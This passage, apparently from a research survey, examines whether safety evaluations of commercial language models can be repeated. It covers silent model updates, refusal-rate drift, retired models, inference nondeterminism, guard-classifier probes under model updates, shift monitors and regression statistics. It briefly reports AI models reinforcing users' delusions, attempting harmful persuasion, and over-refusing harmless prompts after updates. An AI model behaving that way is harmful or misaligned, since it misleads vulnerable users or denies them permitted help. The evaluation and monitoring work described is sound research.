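Weidener and colleagues tested all three versions in the same month, so their result does not show drift under one name, but it does suggest where such drift could arise. Their graders gave safety policy as the reason for 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models, and the team attributes these refusals more to the route by which requests reach the model than to the weights. If a guard classifier is responsible, Anthropic could change the refusal rate of Opus 4.7 without changing its identifier. The prompts are frozen, so a later run could test for such a change.

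Safety behavior can shift in either direction between versions. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared older and newer releases of models that handle both images and text, and found that the newer GPT and Claude models refused less by default while the newer Qwen model refused more. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) measured how often models try to persuade people of harmful things. Google's Gemini endpoints changed twice while the researchers were designing the test, so they tested three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro released between March and June 2025. The last version's attempt rate was about 50 percentage points lower in some of the most extreme categories, such as urging physical violence. A safety score for "Gemini 2.5 Pro" would therefore have meant little without the version.

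### Later tests under one name

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tests drift more directly. It examines how chatbots respond to users who show signs of delusional or conspiratorial thinking. A second language model played the user in 20-turn conversations. Graders looked for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four helpful ones, such as suggesting professional help, and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

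The team compared its own API tests from early October 2025 with an existing benchmark's mid-August results, using the 14 opening prompts common to both. The model name was `gpt-5-chat-latest` each time. A dated GPT-5 snapshot graded the conversations for this comparison. In August, harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one. In October, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a similar factor. Human graders, who rated only the October conversations, put that month's ratio lower, at about 2.6 to 1 in favour of helpful behaviour, so the size of the reversal is less certain than its direction.

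Fourteen conversations is a small sample, and different people ran the two rounds. But the results for GPT-4o, obtained in the same way, stayed roughly level, so a fault in the procedure is less likely. A real change in the model is the best explanation. Such a change would be consistent with OpenAI's description of the model name as an alias for whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses.

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) reports the most sustained test of refusals. Its system, AI Watchman, prompts chatbots to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues, each fixed at one revision, and records which pages they refuse. Some pages belong to several topics, so a complete run has 3,774 entries. It queried the chatbots roughly every two weeks during the summer of 2025, and OpenAI's moderation service about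 once a week.

GPT-4.1's refusal rate rose from 3.58% on 18 August to 4.85% on 26 August and 5.14% on 1 September. This is weak evidence of a trend, because the first run was incomplete and the number of refusals rose only from 183 to 194 between the two complete runs. Over the whole period, GPT-4.1 refused 173 pages on some occasions and repeated them on others. If each of those pages had an even chance of being refused in each run, the totals from two runs of an unchanged model would typically differ by about nine. Most of GPT-4.1's refusals also cited the length of the text, which has little to do with safety.

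Refusal rates changed more on particular topics. GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% in two weeks, and GPT-5's for pages about abortion rose from zero to 20%. Each topic has only about ten pages, so these increases amount to about four pages and two pages. With 52 topics, a few will jump by chance.

Dai and colleagues followed up the abortion result with repeated runs, after GPT-4.1's refusals on that topic had also risen. GPT-4.1 explicitly refused the page "Abortion" in 88 of 100 attempts and evaded the request in the other 12. It never refused an unrelated page on skilled workers. The team had only single runs from before the rise, not a set of 100. But if the explicit refusal rate had been 88% all along, there was only about a 1.4% chance that two earlier runs would both lack an explicit refusal. Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals on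 this topic probably did increase, which seems right. They found no announcement of a policy change, and they acknowledge that they are speculating when they suggest that a Texas bill on abortion medication may have prompted one.

OpenAI's moderation service, by contrast, gave almost constant results. It flagged 89 or 90 of the 3,774 entries in every complete run from late June to early September. An older version of the classifier had flagged only 12.

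*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) claims that a pinned snapshot changed. The paper studies how an evaluator model influences AI agents that adapt to feedback, and reduces each run to a coupling score. With `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` as the evaluator, eight runs in May 2026 averaged 1.176, but eight runs of the same protocol in June all scored exactly zero. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation.

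Chance certainly does not explain the eight scores of exactly zero, but something other than a silent update could. A small change in the format of the answers could have produced the same scores by stopping the researchers' software from reading them, much as formatting marks broke GPT-4's code in 2023. The test also did not measure refusals. The result is a good reason to check pinned snapshots, but by itself it is weak evidence that the weights of one changed.

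### What a sound repeated test needs

Tests at two dates can show that a service's answers differ by more than chance, but not when the change happened, whether it was sudden or gradual, or whether there were several changes. If a provider switched off a guard classifier in April and restored it in May, tests in March and June would miss both changes.

More frequent tests help narrow down when a model changed. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models the same set of more than 12,000 questions almost daily from July to November 2024, during the US presidential campaign. They separated questions whose answers should change with events, such as who will win, from those whose answers should not, such as when the election is. They also included 32 questions on unrelated subjects such as mathematics and medicine. If only the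 election answers change, a new election safeguard is a plausible cause. If the unrelated answers change too, that suggests a wider update. The team found both gradual drifts and abrupt shifts, some of which matched no public announcement.

Researchers also need to ask each question several times on each date. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested one unchanged open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed (the number that fixes the chance element in an answer). For 32% of the prompts, the model's decision to refuse, partly comply or comply changed at least once. If a model refuses a prompt with probability *p*, two independent attempts will differ in whether it refuses with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). So if the model refuses a prompt three times out of four, single attempts on two dates will differ 37.5% of the time even if the model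 has not been updated.

Repeating the questions is expensive. Cen and colleagues spent about $33,000. Dai and colleagues estimate that running their test once a week would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 a year, and a hundred attempts per page would raise that above $1 million. A reasonable compromise would be to repeat a small panel of prompts many times at every date and try a broad set of prompts once each.

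The prompts and settings must stay fixed, including any setting for how long the model reasons before it answers. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained a small open model on varying shares of harmful medical advice. With reasoning on, its answers looked much like those of a model trained on sound advice until the harmful share reached 90%, but with reasoning off, they worsened steadily as that share grew. A tester who used the model only with reasoning on would have missed most of the drift.

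The scoring classifier has to stay frozen too. When *The Instability of Safety* used a different judge model for Llama's answers, the share of prompts with inconsistent decisions was 27.3% instead of 32%. Even a frozen judge can miss changes in its blind spots, as Kaplan points out. Dai and colleagues ran into this problem when they detected refusals with a list of phrases and had to write an almost entirely new list for GPT-5. Their count also leaves out answers that offer a summary instead of the requested text, a form of evasion that has become more common.

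Kaplan recommends first comparing two independent samples from the same model to learn how large a difference chance alone produces. A study that finds no change should also state how large a change it could have missed. For instance, zero refusals in 100 attempts are compatible with a true refusal rate of about 3%.

Finally, the test needs a control, which should be an open model that the researchers have downloaded and run themselves with unchanged software. RefusalBench includes an open Llama model as a control, but the team accessed it through a hosted service, whose operator could alter it. If a fixed model's results change by more than chance would explain, something in the test has changed. If they stay stable while the commercial service's results change, the service has probably changed, though researchers can't tell from the answers whether the provider altered the weights, the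 system prompt or the guard classifier.

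## Attempts to rerun published results that depended on a commercial model

Anyone checking a published safety result usually has only the paper and whatever its authors released with it. Several teams have tried to rerun papers that relied on commercial language models, or have counted how many could be rerun. Most attempts produced a different result or no result. Drift is one possible reason, but missing files, unnamed model versions, retired models and chance explain many of these failures.

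### What the NeurIPS programme asked for

Machine learning had trouble with reproducibility before commercial language models became common. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre et al., 2020) describes how NeurIPS, a leading conference in the field, responded in 2019. The organisers encouraged researchers to release the code for accepted papers, invited volunteers to reproduce those papers, and required all authors to fill in a checklist. The checklist covered whether the paper clearly described the model or algorithm, explained how the experiments were run, defined its measures and gave error bars.

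The share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to about 74%, but statistical reporting lagged. Authors said they had defined their measures in 87% of submissions, but marked error bars as not applicable in 36%.

Pineau and colleagues define reproducibility much as the ACM does, and assume that any change in the analytical tools, such as a different computer, is small enough to ignore. That assumption is reasonable when researchers trained the model themselves, because others can rebuild it from the code and data. If the model is a remote service, the released code contains only a request to that service, and two years later it may still run without errors but reach a different model.

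### Results lost with a model

Codex, an OpenAI model for writing computer code, is an early example of a model whose withdrawal prevented researchers from rerunning published results. In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would end support for Codex. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* reports 96 computer science papers with "Codex" in their abstracts and describes this as an undercount.

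OpenAI recommended GPT-3.5 as a replacement for Codex. But a replacement, even a better one, is of little use for checking an old result, because a failed rerun could be due to either the change of model or an error in the original paper. After criticism, OpenAI let researchers apply for continued access to Codex for a limited period. At the time, it kept snapshots of its newer models for only three months.

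*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) matched the models named in 5,242 biomedical abstracts to their retirement dates. Each model in a paper was counted separately, for a total of 8,931 mentions. In 42% of them, the provider had retired the model before the paper appeared or was due to retire it within two years. The model was already retired at publication in 256 cases. Of these, 57 involved Claude Sonnet 3.5, which Anthropic offered for 16 months. They make up a third of all the papers that named that model.

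Wolfrath and colleagues left out abstracts that said only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", since those names don't identify a model. The problem is therefore probably worse than they found, although some of those papers may give the version in the main text.

A request for a retired snapshot returns an error, so the person rerunning the study knows that the model is missing. But if the study used an alias that now points to a different model, the request still succeeds, and nothing in the resulting number shows that the model has changed.

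### Five studies that would run

The most thorough attempt to rerun such work comes from software engineering. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers from two 2024 conferences. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of the 69 came with code and data that looked complete. Only eight of the 18 specified an exact model version. The team got five of the 18 to run and reproduced two of them only partly and the other three not at all.

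The researchers repeated most experiments 30 times and checked whether the original figure fell within the range that covered 95% of their own results. The table gives one or two examples from four of the five studies.

| Task | Original figure | 95% range in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Translating Python code into other languages | 79.9% | 45.6% to 55.3% |
| Translating Go code into other languages | 85.5% | 50.1% to 54.5% |
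| Summarising PHP code (quality score) | 19.99 | 16.6 to 17.0 |
| Detecting security flaws (precision) | 75.2% | 53.1% to 81.5% |
| Parsing log files from the program Proxifier (score) | 1.000 | 1.000 to 1.000 |

The gap in code translation is far too large for chance, since the best of 15 runs on Python reached only 56%. But it may not be due to drift. The original paper named only "GPT-4", so Angermeir and colleagues had to guess the version and chose `gpt-4-0613`. They also had to rebuild the software that ran the translated programs. A wrong guess or a difference in the rebuilt software could have lowered the score.

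The other two failures also don't show that a fixed snapshot changed. The code-summarising paper gave no exact version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The third paper, on generating search patterns from plain English, specified the June 2023 version, but its released code did not, and Angermeir and colleagues reran it with a later snapshot. Only five of that paper's 26 figures fell within the expected range. They wanted to test OpenAI's promise that pinned snapshots stay stable, but too few of the papers had pinned one.

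The reruns show that a paper's conclusion can fail along with its numbers. The code-summarising paper reported that its way of enriching prompts beat a simpler method, but in the reruns it did worse than that method for Python and PHP. Most of the paper's experiments used `code-davinci-002`, a Codex model, and nobody could repeat those.

A successful rerun may also be weak evidence of reproducibility if scores vary widely between runs. About two thirds of the results on detecting security flaws fell within the expected range. But for one prompt, precision (the share of reported flaws that were real) varied between 50% and 82% from run to run, so almost any plausible original figure would have passed. The log-parsing result is more convincing because 25 of 32 original figures fell within the range even though scores barely varied.

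Most of the obstacles, such as missing scripts, unstated software versions and bugs in the code, had nothing to do with language models. Retired models were the only obstacle specific to commercial services, and they affected at least four of the 18 papers. The reruns themselves may no longer be repeatable, because they used versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo that OpenAI had scheduled for retirement on 23 October 2026.

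### Papers that say only "GPT-4"

Unnamed versions are common beyond those 18 papers. Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, checked 640 papers and their released materials, without rerunning the experiments. They found that 32% of the papers, and 41% of those from 2025, had missing or vague version information for models, datasets or ordinary software. The 2025 papers come from only three top conferences, so the rise from earlier years may partly reflect a different mix of papers. Only 13% of the 640 had none of the problems the team looked for.

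Security research bears more closely on safety claims, but its record is no better. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 that either used language models for security work or tested the models' own security. Of these, 53 gave too little detail to identify the exact model, and another nine had the same problem in part. None of these 62 papers discussed the problem.

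Evertz and colleagues then measured how much the omission can change results. They rebuilt a published detector of hateful posts on X, whose paper named the model only as "GPT-4", and ran it with three OpenAI snapshots. The counts below assume a test set of 416 posts, 156 of them hateful, which fits the percentages they report.

| Snapshot | Hateful posts flagged (of 156) | Other posts flagged (of 260) |
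|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4-0613` | 128 | 19 |
| `gpt-4-0125-preview` | 64 | 3 |
| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | 96 | 13 |

The detector is a safety classifier, and it caught half as many hateful posts on the second snapshot as on the first. It had no threshold to change, and the drop came from a difference in what the two models classified as hateful. For example, one post abused an unvaccinated person in crude terms. The first snapshot classified it as hate against a group, while GPT-4.1 classified it as toxic but not hateful because it did not incite violence or hatred.

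The comparison somewhat overstates the ambiguity, because GPT-4.1 is a separate model with its own name and OpenAI sold the second snapshot as GPT-4 Turbo. These changes are larger than most silent updates. Still, a reader who knew only that the study used "GPT-4" could easily have picked either of the first two snapshots.

### Why identical requests can get different answers

Using a fixed random seed does not guarantee identical answers from a hosted language model, even if the provider has changed nothing. Neither does setting the temperature to 0, at which the model always takes the most probable next token (a word or part of a word).

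The cause is rounding. Computers store floating-point numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme case. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1.

A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the order in which its software adds numbers depends on the batch size. Because batch size varies with how busy the service is, the same request can produce slightly different probabilities at different times. This usually has no effect, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer may then differ. Setting a seed doesn't prevent this because it controls only the random draws, as *The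 Token Not Taken* (2026) points out.

Thinking Machines, an AI company, found that the unpredictable order in which processors finish their work does not cause repeated runs of ordinary text generation to differ, though engineers had often blamed it. When its researchers repeated one large multiplication a thousand times on a graphics processor, the results were bit-for-bit identical.

The remedy is a set of batch-invariant kernels, low-level routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, tested a deterministic mode based on this idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that, with 50 trials per test, the normal mode gave up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode gave only one in every test.

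The fix reduces speed somewhat and works only for a given combination of hardware and software. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites work in which the number and type of processors also changed a model's answers at temperature 0. Researchers who run an open model themselves can control these conditions, but customers of a commercial service depend on the provider, which might move a snapshot to new machines without altering its weights.

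Batching seems to have little effect on refusals. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, varied the batch conditions for three small open models. Automated scoring flagged 63 answers as possible changes, but Kadadekar read them and judged only 17 to be real. Most of the rest were scoring artefacts, such as reworded refusals. The corrected rate was about 0.16% of answers. When Kadadekar reran 55 of the suspect cases, 22 changed label again with standard kernels and none did with batch-invariant kernels.

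The rate varied across models in Kadadekar's larger test of 15, from zero to 2.39%. *The Instability of Safety* reports much higher rates for Llama 3.1 8B, which made inconsistent decisions on 7.8% of harmful prompts at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. That study compared several runs per prompt and used a judge model, so part of the gap may come from the scoring. For AI agents that work through many steps, temperature 0 may not reduce variation at all. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran a coding benchmark ten times per configuration and found at least as much spread at temperature 0 as at higher settings.

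### One safety benchmark, five times

Most people use chatbots at temperatures above 0, and safety tests often do the same. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how reliable such a test is when nothing changes. It used SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 requests that a model should refuse, covering 44 kinds of harm. The score is the share of requests the model fulfils. A fixed grading model, run at temperature 0, marked every answer.

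The team ran the benchmark five times at temperature 0.7 on the same copy of each model. The researchers thought the scores varied enough that a lucky or unlucky run could change the conclusion about a model's safety. Scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models (those trained further on a smaller dataset) than for the originals.

A short calculation gives an upper limit on this kind of noise. Suppose a model fulfils each of the 440 requests with a probability of one half, which is the most unpredictable case. The standard deviation of its score is then

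√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 440) = 0.024,

or 2.4 percentage points, and two runs will differ by more than 6.6 points about one time in twenty. Real models are more predictable on most requests, so their scores vary less. Even so, a claim that a new safeguard cut harmful answers by 2 or 3 points needs more than one run of each system.

Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned a small Llama model five times on the same data, changing only the random seed. After four passes through the data, the models scored from 0.73 to 0.82. This spread reflects chance in both the training and the answers. It suggests that a provider could retrain a model on unchanged data and shift its safety score by several points without intending to change its behaviour.

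The study had a further problem with a commercial model, GPT-4o-mini. Partway through, OpenAI warned the researchers that it had flagged their account for generating political campaign material, almost certainly because ten of the benchmark's requests ask for it. They dropped those ten and continued with the remaining 430. Anyone who reruns a safety benchmark on a hosted service may therefore have to use a different set of questions, because the test counts as misuse under the provider's rules. Part of the study also relied on toxicity scores from the Perspective API, which is due to close soon.

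### What a paper needs to record

Wolfrath and colleagues want journals to require papers to state the exact model version, just as clinical studies must report drug lot numbers. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) asks for the version, the configuration and the date of the study. It also mentions the system fingerprint, a code that OpenAI returns to identify its server configuration, though the code changes often. Safety results need more detail because a classifier may have filtered the answers, scored them or both.

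| Item | What to write down | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | The full identifier, such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | Requesting the same model while the provider still offers it |
| Classifier revision | The version of the scoring classifier and any prompt that defines harm for it, plus whatever the provider discloses about the guard | Telling a change in the answers from a change in the scoring |
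| Threshold | The cut-off for each category of harm | Turning stored scores back into the original decisions |
| Date | The first and last day of testing | Checking the results against announced updates |
| Serving provider | The company and channel, and for an open model the serving software, hardware and numerical precision | Rebuilding the conditions of the test |
| Raw outputs | Every answer, score, refusal and error message | Scoring the same answers again |

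The paper should also give the prompts, the temperature and other generation settings, the number of runs, and the spread of results across runs. Without the spread, a later team can't judge whether its own result differs from the original by more than chance.

Authors who can't find out which version of a guard classifier was running should say so. If space or effort is short, they should prioritize raw outputs, which remain useful after the provider has retired both the model and the classifier. Some outputs, such as working instructions for a weapon, will be too dangerous to publish. An archive could hold those under restricted access, and authors could state in the paper who may see them.

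## Controlled experiments: what a small model change does to a classifier and to a regression test

In most reruns of published work, several things had changed at once, so nobody could tell how much of the difference came from the model. Controlled experiments change one thing at a time. Some alter a language model and check whether a classifier attached to it still works. Others run two versions of a model on the same cases and count the answers that change.

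### Classifiers built on another model's embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, with which a language model represents a piece of text. A company can build a cheap safety classifier by taking embeddings from a model it already runs and training a simple formula on them. The usual choice is logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant:

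score = *w* · *z* + *b*

Here *z* is the embedding, *w* the list of weights and *b* the constant. The default threshold is zero. Researchers call such a classifier a linear probe. Training one takes only a few hundred labelled examples, and running it takes almost no extra compute because the model has already computed *z*.

The probe's weights suit only the model that produced its training embeddings. As a simplified example, suppose insults raise the 17th number in the embedding, but after an update they raise the 40th instead. The probe will still apply its old weight to the 17th number and return a score without an error message. A provider can therefore break a guard classifier by updating only the embedding model. Classifiers that process the text themselves, such as Perspective or Llama Guard, don't have this weakness.

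### Simulated drift

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested how much change such a classifier can withstand. They took 10,000 reader comments, half of them toxic, from Civil Comments, a public collection that people have rated for toxicity. They used 7,000 for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and 2,000 for testing. The embeddings came from two open Qwen models, a base model with 0.6 billion parameters and an instruction-tuned model with 4 billion. They scaled every embedding to length one and trained a logistic regression on each model's embeddings.

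The team altered the test embeddings in three ways and ran the classifier on them, without updating either model. Gaussian drift adds random noise to each number in an embedding, directional drift adds one fixed vector to every embedding, and the third method rotates the embeddings. The parameter σ sets the size of the change and ranges from 0 to 0.15 in the main runs.

The main measure was AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random toxic comment a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing would give 50%. AUC started between 85% and 90% and fell by less than 5% while σ was below 0.01. At σ = 0.028, it was 49.75%, and it stayed near 50% as the drift increased.

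The classifier's confidence fell much less, from an average of 85% to 73%. It made 72% of its errors with confidence above 80%, and when it reported 90% confidence, it was right only 56% of the time. Logistic regression bases confidence on how far the score is from zero, so noise that pushes a score far to the wrong side produces a confident error. An operator who tracked only average confidence could easily miss the failure. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that providers should retrain these classifiers with every model update.

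The mechanism is real, but there are several problems with the numbers. The paper equates σ = 0.02 with a rotation of about 1°. However, its formula for Gaussian drift adds noise with that standard deviation to each of the embedding's 896 coordinates, so the noise vector has a length of about 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6. Adding this random vector to an embedding of length 1 rotates it by about 31°, which is not a small change.

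The result for directional drift is also puzzling. Adding the same vector to every embedding moves all the scores by nearly the same amount, so the ranking of the comments, and therefore the AUC, should hardly change. But Sahoo and colleagues report that all three kinds of drift reduced AUC to about 50%. The drift they applied may therefore have differed from the formula they give.

They also report that toxic and harmless comments were less clearly separated in the instruction-tuned model's embeddings, which they attribute to alignment training. But that model is almost seven times as large as the base model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training.

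Most importantly, random noise is a poor approximation of a real update, because retraining changes embeddings in a consistent way, so that similar texts tend to move together. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may behave differently and that the size of drift in production is unknown.

### Real successor models

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested actual updates. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models and applied them, unchanged, to two successors of each: a reasoning model distilled by DeepSeek and the original developer's own chat model. The 450 prompts came from XSTest, which pairs harmless questions that contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?") with harmful ones that use the same words.

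| Base model | AUC on the base model | AUC on the distilled model | AUC on the chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.872 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.925 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.926 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.938 |

The probes worked about as well on the successors as on the original models, although the representations had changed a good deal. Distillation had rotated the models' internal vectors for individual prompts by roughly 16° to 38°, a range that includes the simulation's 31°. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had also rotated, by 17° to 35° across all the successors. A probe's score changes only when a vector moves along the direction of the probe's weights, and part of the movement seems to have been in other directions.

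However, a classifier's decisions can change even when its AUC is stable. Tsatsos also ran the probes, at their default threshold, on 1,319 harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts from another test. They flagged 29% to 42% of these prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. If all scores rise together, their ranking and the AUC stay the same, but more prompts cross the threshold. A company that checked only AUC after an update would conclude that its guard still worked, even though users saw many more refusals.

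Other probes have held up less well. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested a probe that tracked information in the prompt, rather than harm, as a model went through further reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 when it was trained only on the starting model, but only to 0.792 when it was retrained at each stage, so retraining recovered about half the loss.

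How well a probe carries over also depends on the token position it uses. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes for a text's authorship carried over well after post-training when they used positions within the text, but only partly at the final position, where the answer forms. Sahoo and colleagues used the last token, which may be the more fragile choice.

If the new model comes from another family, the probes must first be converted. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) did this with a rotation between pairs of models, which they calculated using 600 neutral sentences. On three tests that concerned only the prompt, the converted probes kept 94% to 99.5% of the above-chance performance of probes trained directly on the new model. They did worse at predicting sycophancy, meaning whether a model would change its answer to suit the user, partly because the models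 differed in when they did this.

On this evidence, a modest update need not ruin a probe, but nobody should assume that an old threshold still fits.

### When the users change instead

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a monitor for input shift on four classifiers. Input shift is a change in what users send. The classifiers were two small models fine-tuned for the study (DeBERTa and Text-Moderation) and two larger guard models (Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma).

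The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference set from the start of the stream. For every cut-off, it calculates the share of scores below that cut-off in each set. The largest gap between the two shares is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, and the monitor raises an alarm when this gap exceeds a limit derived from streams without a shift.

Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a different kind. Leong preregistered 3,600 combinations of conditions but ran only 800, covering four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window sizes and 20 random seeds. The table gives the average number of prompts between the start of the shift and the alarm.

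| Kind of shift | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased harmful prompts | 28 | 35 | 70 | 86 |
| Harmful prompts in Singlish | 32 | 33 | 94 | 83 |
| Harmful passages inside long harmless texts | 25 | 30 | 47 | 44 |
| Jailbreaks from public collections | 24 | 25 | 42 | 28 |
| Prompts with a suffix optimised to fool a classifier | 37 | 25 | 28 | 28 |

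The monitor eventually raised an alarm in all 800 runs. Leong counted only 694 (86.8%) as valid detections, because in the rest the monitor had also raised an alarm before the shift began or on a matching stream with no shift. The false alarm rate on streams without a shift ranged from 2.0% to 9.5% across classifiers. DeBERTa was the only classifier tested on harmless prompts from a mixture of sources. Its false alarm rate was 5.4 times as high on that mixture until Leong recalibrated the monitor.

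These delays are probably shorter than they would be in practice, because most streams switched abruptly from harmless prompts to harmful ones, a much bigger change than a service would normally see. In a simulation where only some of the later prompts were of the new kind, those prompts had to make up 20% of the later traffic before the monitor detected the shift at least 80% of the time. An alarm also doesn't necessarily indicate harm. The test software cut each prompt to 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful passage from 200 of the 300 long texts, but the monitor still reacted to them.

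Leong never changed a classifier during a stream, so the study does not show how the monitor would respond to a silent update, but the response is fairly clear from the logic of the method.

| What changes | Monitor of users' texts | Monitor of scores | Rerun of a fixed set of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users send different material | Alarm likely | Alarm likely | No change |
| The provider retrains the classifier | No alarm | Alarm only if the overall spread of scores changes | Scores change |
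| The provider moves the threshold | No alarm | No alarm | Same scores, different decisions |

Monitoring users' texts can't reveal a new classifier, because the update doesn't change the texts. Monitoring scores may reveal a shift, but the operator could easily attribute it to a change in users' behavior. Score monitoring could also miss an update that raises some texts' scores and lowers others' by similar amounts, since the overall distribution would stay the same. Finding such a change requires comparing the two versions' scores text by text.

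### Negative flips and McNemar's test

A regression test is meant to compare versions in this way. A case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong is a negative flip, and the reverse is a positive flip. Suppose a provider tests two versions of a guard classifier on the same 10,000 requests.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 8,700 | 300 | 9,000 |
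| Old version wrong | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. It would have risen by the same amount if the update had repaired 200 cases and broken none, so overall accuracy does not show the 300 new failures.

Researchers measure such failures in several ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides the negative flips by all cases, which gives a negative flip rate of 3%. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the cases that the old version got right, which gives 3.3%. Published rates are comparable only if they use the same denominator. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) instead measures the share of the new version's errors that the old version did not make, which here is 300 of 800, or 37.5%.

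McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, checks whether the two versions differ in accuracy by more than chance would explain. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapt it to language models. The 8,700 cases that both versions got right and the 500 that both got wrong say nothing about which version is better, so the test ignores them. If the versions were equally accurate, the remaining 800 cases should split about evenly, like 800 coin tosses. With *b* negative flips and *c* positive flips, the test statistic is

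(*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) = (300 − 500)² ÷ 800 = 50.

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so the new version is almost certainly more accurate on requests of this kind. Treating the two accuracy scores as coming from separate sets of requests would ignore the pairing and overstate the uncertainty.

But the test only compares the number of new failures with the number of repairs. If an update broke 400 cases and repaired 400, the statistic would be zero even though 800 decisions had changed. The test also doesn't account for which cases failed. Suppose 400 of the requests concern self-harm, the old version handled 360 of them correctly, and 100 of the 300 new failures fall in this group, with no repairs. Accuracy on self-harm then drops from 90% to 65% while the overall score improves. A safety case that relied on the self-harm result would no longer hold.

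### How many answers real updates change

Negative flips are common when developers release new models. Sheng and Lu compared successive versions of small open models. Qwen3-8B scored 2.1 percentage points higher than its predecessor on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, but it missed 365 of the 1,245 questions that the old model had answered correctly. On simple arithmetic, it missed only 31 of the 1,196 problems that the old model had solved.

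Some of these flips may be due to chance, because even an unchanged model's results can vary from run to run. Kübler and colleagues reran Llama 3.1 8B, sometimes with different hardware or serving software, and found that 1.3% to 2.8% of results flipped in either direction. In the worked example, that rate would account for 130 to 280 of the 800 flips.

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked every question ten times to account for chance. He borrowed a method from clinical psychology that counts a patient as changed only if the difference exceeds the measurement error. On 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, Llama 3.1 was 1.6 points more accurate than Llama 3. It did reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%, and its performance on physics got worse overall. The same Qwen update improved accuracy by 2.8 points, with 15.3% of questions better and 12.7% worse, but the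 number that got worse was within the range produced by randomly swapping the version labels.

A single run per version was a poor substitute for repeated runs. For the Llama pair, it missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes it showed were noise. Cacioli estimates that three runs per question are enough for a reliability of 0.90, so a sound comparison need not take ten times as many runs.

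The number of flips alone doesn't show whether a model has become worse. Kübler and colleagues tested versions of Llama 3.1 8B run at lower numerical precision, a change a provider could make without renaming the model. One version flipped 8.7% of results with no loss of accuracy. Another flipped 9.0% and lost 0.79 percentage points, which their version of McNemar's test clearly detected as a real decline. With about 20,000 questions, the test could detect a drop of 0.3 points in a larger model.

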